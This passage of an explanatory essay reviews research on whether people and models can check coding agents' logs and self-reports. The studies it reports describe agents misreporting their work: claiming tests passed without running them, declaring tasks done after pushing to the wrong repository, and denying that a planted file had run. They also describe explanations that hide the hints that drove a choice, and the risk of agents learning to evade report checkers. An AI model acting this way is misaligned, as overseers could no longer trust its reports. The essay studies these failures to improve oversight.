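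The researchers took the 37 tasks from a collection of 76, using the batches that were ready for analysis. The sample was therefore not random, and it included fewer of the hardest tasks. The difference was larger for the other 39 tasks, at 46.2 points, so there is no sign that the selection exaggerated the result. But all the tasks were repairs to Python projects, and building something new may call for a different kind of report.

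It is less clear how much of the missing information matters to a supervisor. Two models judged the usefulness of a sample of questions, and the difference was still 36.1 points on the 125 that both considered relevant. No person checked those judgements or supervised an agent in the study. A model acting as supervisor changed its next instruction more often when the researchers gave it a missing fact than when they repeated a known one, but only one of the seven instructions they examined by hand explicitly addressed the new fact. Real supervisors also don't depend entirely on reading afterwards. In Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and watching it work, as well as reviewing the result.

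Another limit is that each question started from a fact in the record. If the rate-limit agent had forgotten `export.py`, or had never thought about the number of processes, the extractor might have found no fact to base a question on. The score of 92.7 per cent is therefore a share of what the record contained, which may leave out things a supervisor might want to know.

The reader also knew from each question what to look for. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed this help in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They then gave models the session up to the objection and asked which decisions the user ought to check. Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the disputed decision. Reorganising the record so that each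 action appeared with the request and response it belonged to improved most of the scores, but the best was still only 0.52. The user's objection identifies one decision, and others in the same session may also have deserved a check. Even so, the models often missed the decision the user went on to dispute, although they had the evidence in front of them.

### People who check an agent's work

People also miss problems when they have the evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement in the written brief but passed the available checks. The participants could read the brief and the code and run their own tests. They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement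 at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The participants had both the baseline and the finished work, but they still had to compare them carefully to find the defect.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reading an agent's traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent worked in a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI, whose trace combines descriptions of the agent's actions with its explanations, summaries and screenshots.

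In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's price and used an estimate, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two participants realised this, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

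The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. A flowchart showed the main actions in order, a text with citations linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39.1 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52.2 per cent with the text with citations and 65.2 per cent with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The specification took the longest to use.

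The flowchart is the design most like an action log. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sequence of sensible steps can hide a mistake in how one was carried out. The specification instead gave participants a baseline and a list of assumptions. One participant valued it because, unlike the other designs, it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

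For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
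| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The improvement in accuracy was 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35, and the confidence interval for its effect size runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study can't show whether the interface improved accuracy. The evidence is slightly stronger for the increase in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer, because that interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

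The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The researchers prepared these marks by hand but followed the agent's own text even where it was wrong, so participants saw a green tick when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that such ticks may have made people more confident in wrong answers.

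## How far an agent's account of its own work can be believed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed their participants green ticks that were only as reliable as the agent's own claims. How much a reader can trust a claim depends partly on what it is about, because a reader can check some claims against the log in seconds and others hardly at all.

### How to check each kind of claim

Suppose the agent in the rate-limit run had ended with this report: "I added the limit to the search, orders and profile routes, and it works. I did not change the export route. I kept the counts in memory because the service runs as a single process." The report contains five kinds of claim.

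| Kind of claim | In the example | What a reader can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent added the limit to three routes | Lines 6 to 8 of the log, and the diff |
| Outcome | The limit works | The action that tested it, in line 10 |
| Non-action | The agent did not change the export route | The absence of any edit to `export.py` |
| Assumption | The service runs as a single process | Nothing in the log or the diff, though the server's configuration file would settle it |
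| Reason | The agent chose memory because of this | Nothing in the log or the diff |

To check an outcome, the reader has to find the action that tested it and then ask whether the test covers everything the agent claimed. Line 10 shows that a test passed, but the test sent requests only to the search route and ran in one process. For the other two routes, "it works" is only a reasonable guess.

The table also shows a problem with any written account. A reader can check a claim only against other evidence of the same fact, and where the log supplies that evidence, the reader could have done without the account. Readers most need the account to learn the agent's reasons, which they have the least evidence to check. Assumptions are a partial exception. It may take an expert to think of asking how many processes the service runs, but once the agent has raised the question, anyone with access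 to the server can answer it.

Agents' reports mostly concern what the log already contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model extract more than 20,000 claims from final messages and sort them into actions, outcomes and non-actions. They did not count reasons or assumptions. Actions made up 62.7 per cent of the claims, outcomes 32.0 per cent and non-actions 5.3 per cent. Reports referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions, which is unsurprising because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But agents used most of their few claims to describe actions, which are the easiest thing to look up.

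### Actions and outcomes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used simple rules to compare the claims with the log. If a claim named a file or command, a program looked for the first log entry with that name. If the agent claimed to have left something alone, the program checked that the log showed no action on it. These rules settled 45.2 per cent of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others.

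The researchers then judged 99 of the model's claims by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The person and the model agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6 per cent. If each had given out the same number of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 45.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

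```
kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185
```

This is far too low for the checker to be useful, and most of the checker's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected. Overall, the checking procedure found 35.3 per cent of claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower limit and draw no conclusions from it.

In many of the claims that the person rejected, the agent reported an outcome without having taken the action that would have established it. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text but never running a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, although the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the agents may well have believed these claims.

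In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, with the records of the work before each report. One researcher made the comparison and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent). A claim counted only if the records contradicted it or the agent had asserted something specific that went beyond them. The lack of a test was not enough.

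To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were mistaken. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| What was wrong | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent had pushed its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
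| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why a program played no sound, stated as fact |
| Evidence attributed to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

Agents that made these mistakes had often done real work. Before the agent reported "Done", it had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a reader who checked only that the tests had run would have found nothing wrong. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

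The 69.3 per cent figure describes the mistakes that people catch, which may not be the ones that agents make most often. A user who reads "it works" discovers the error when the feature fails, but nothing fails when an agent gives a false reason for a choice. None of the study's eleven subtypes covers an agent's reasons for its own decisions; a "faulty technical explanation" is a mistake about why the software misbehaves.

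The admitted cases came from a larger collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). In 20,574 sessions, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. This isn't the share of sessions with a false report, because one session can have several episodes and developers often fix a problem without mentioning it.

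The share of episodes with misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections became less frequent overall. But when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period, so the changing mix of sessions may account for some of the increase.

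A fourth study seems to give a much more favourable result. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests written by agents with the code and found a serious mismatch in only 406, or 1.7 per cent. They scored each pull request on whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task.

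The score found only 54.8 per cent of the clear mismatches in a sample that people had labelled, and it did not count partly wrong descriptions as mismatches. It also can't detect most overstated success. A description of the rate limit would pass if it mentioned the right files, even if it ended with "works across all servers". The 1.7 per cent is therefore compatible with the much higher share of faulty reports that Yang, He and colleagues found by reading them.

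Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4 per cent, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0 per cent understated the extent of the change, and 18.8 per cent were placeholders or incomplete. Reviewers accepted 28.3 per cent of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0 per cent of the others. But the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and "work in progress" labels, so some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, and reviewers may have rejected them without noticing any false statement.

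### Things the agent says it did not do

A reader can usually confirm that an agent left a file unchanged, because the diff covers every change to the project. Other claims about what an agent didn't do are harder to check. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a file with the same name as a standard part of the programming language Python. When a program tries to load that part, Python may load the planted file instead, so an agent can run the file through an ordinary command that doesn't mention it.

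In one study, 15 models did a simple data-processing job while a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded changes to the file system. A planted file ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those trials, the agent never mentioned the problem in a final report. In three of the other 13, the agent denied that the file had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs.

A reader who searched the log for a command naming the file might have found none and accepted the denial. But the file could run without leaving an entry that named it, so the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the log did not happen, fails here.

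### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether reports describe this plan rather than the work when the two differ. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

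```
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

drift = LCS(report, plan) / length of report
        − LCS(report, log) / length of report
```

Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan. Drift, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call "repair", is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the work. Suppose the rate-limit agent had planned to read the routes, write the limit, run a test and update the README, and later reported that it had done all four:

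```
Plan     read, write, execute, write
Log      read (4 times), write (5 times), execute
Report   read, write, execute, write
```

The log contains the first three planned steps in order but has no second round of writing after the test, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The report matches the plan completely and matches the log in three steps out of four, so drift is also 0.25. If the agent had left the README out of its report, drift would have been zero.

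Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and when agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, and drift can't be above zero. More generally:

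```
drift ≤ divergence × (length of plan / length of report)
```

The highest possible drift therefore rises with divergence, whatever agents write. The correlation probably makes the tendency look stronger than it is, though the tendency may still be real, since reports don't have to reach that limit. Running the same calculation on reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas alone.

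The measure also doesn't distinguish between actions of the same type. An agent that edited the orders route but claimed to have edited the export route would get the same score as one that told the truth. A positive score can also come from different faults, such as presenting real steps in a tidier order, which Parnas and Clements would have approved of, or reporting a README update that never happened.

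### Testing a stated reason

Nobody can confirm a reason from the log, but a researcher can make one change to the input and run the model again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this to give faithfulness a practical definition. The researcher checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the change to the input.

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation does not mention it |
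|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | Faithful | A real influence is missing |
| Decision stayed the same | The explanation cites something that made no difference | Faithful |

Suppose an agent has been choosing a shared store for the request counts. A researcher then gives the project an old script that counts log-ins in memory, and the agent now chooses memory too. If it explains that it wanted to avoid adding another piece of software, the explanation is unfaithful, even though the reason is a good one. One pair of runs proves little, because a model may choose differently by chance, so researchers look at many pairs.

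Work on this question usually starts from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who added hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not apply to all reasoning models. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

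Young also searched the texts for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Users of coding agents often receive the final text without the trace. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of the hint and suppress it in their answers. Part of the difference may simply be due to length, since final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and have less room for any particular word. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes acknowledgement, which means only that such words appear, from faithfulness, because a model can mention a hint in its trace without admitting that it followed it.

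Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from an agent's work. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four proprietary models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a more practical decision. The model must either deploy a system immediately, for instance in a hospital, or look at safety evidence first. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling scores zero. The model is given the penalty for looking, c, and the probability, p, that looking would reveal a problem.

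Almost all the models' explanations weighed expected gains against expected losses. Taken literally, such reasoning depends heavily on p. If every hidden problem leads to a failure, and the model cancels when it finds one, the expected scores are:

```
deploy at once    100(1 − p) − 150p
look first        100(1 − p) − c
```

Looking is therefore worthwhile when c is less than 150p. A model should give up to 15 points for the evidence when the probability is 10 per cent, and up to 105 when it is 70 per cent. Looking took away 0, 10, 30 or 60 points in the test, so a model that reasoned this way would look only when it lost 0 or 10 points at the lower probability, and in every case at the higher one. In the experiment, the same increase in probability raised no model's rate of looking by more than 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect. OpenAI's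 o3 looked in 15 per cent of runs when the severity was negligible and 89 per cent when it was high.

Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had declined to look. Removing the cost reversed the decision in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Raising the stated probability to 70 per cent reversed it in 9 per cent of cases for o3, 19 per cent for GPT-5.5, 30 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, the models often cited the probability in their explanations. They seldom mentioned how the prompt presented the evidence, such as in a named report or as scattered records, although this could change borderline decisions. Tafveez chose cases where each change was likely to matter, so the percentages show what can drive a decision, not how often it does.

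People also explain their choices with sensible reasons that were not the real ones. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

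Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices and instead infer them from general beliefs about why people make such choices. In several of their studies, outsiders who were only told about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. This suggests that an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of special knowledge of its own choice if any competent engineer could have given the same reason after reading the request and the diff.

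The shoppers in the stocking experiment may have given true but incomplete answers. Perhaps the last pair they handled did seem softer, and they chose it for that reason without knowing what had caused the impression. Similarly, a hint may make one answer look more convincing to a model, which then reports the arguments that convinced it. The test counts this report as unfaithful because it omits the hint. The omission still matters to a reviewer, who needs to know that an old script, rather than the merits of the design, decided the choice.

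Researchers can also test a model by altering its reasoning before it acts, which they can't do with shoppers. *RFEval* (2026) inserts different reasoning and checks whether the answer changes with it. In the rate-limit run, a researcher could replace "there is one process" in the trace with "there are four" and let the agent continue. If the agent still wrote `hits = {}`, the original sentence probably didn't lead to the choice. The final report can't be tested this way, because the agent writes it after making the choice.

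### Why an unreliable account may still be useful

A defender of written accounts can accept all this and still argue that an account can be worth having even if it is unreliable, because it commits the agent to definite claims that other people can check and hold against the agent.

The evidence supports this reply for actions and outcomes. OverclaimBench could expose false claims of a full review because the agents had made them in writing. Automatic checking has also improved since the failed checker. When Yang, He and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.7 per cent of those that people had identified. With instructions based on the researchers' categories, it caught 87.0 per cent, and 90.9 per cent of its flags were correct. The people who identified the claims worked for the same project that designed the instructions, so both may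 miss some of the same problems.

An agent's admission of failure, such as "I did not test several processes", seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, such as "the limit works". *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the records. In 6 of 42 reports on creating an agent and 3 of 19 on improving one, the coding agent claimed to have completed something that the records showed it had not. The records did not contradict any report that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, though, and a report that admits one gap may still omit others.

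The reply holds for assumptions even if the agent noticed them only while writing the report. Once the agent mentions the single process, the developer can check it without trusting the agent.

The developer can check only part of a stated reason this way. They can confirm that a shared store would mean running another piece of software, but not that this was why the agent rejected it. Running the task again in a project that already has a shared store would test the reason, but few people would do that for one design choice.

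A colleague who is caught giving false reasons may lose people's trust and be more careful next time, but a coding agent often starts the next session with no memory of the last. Its users bear the consequences. In the cases that Yang, He and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

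The company that trains the model can penalise false claims, but this could make reports less useful, because an agent could avoid the penalty by making very few definite statements. For example, it could write "The counter has limitations in larger deployments", which is almost impossible to refute, instead of "one address could get 400 requests a minute through", which could be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The method should give all three the same mark for the work, but give only the accurate one full marks as a report.
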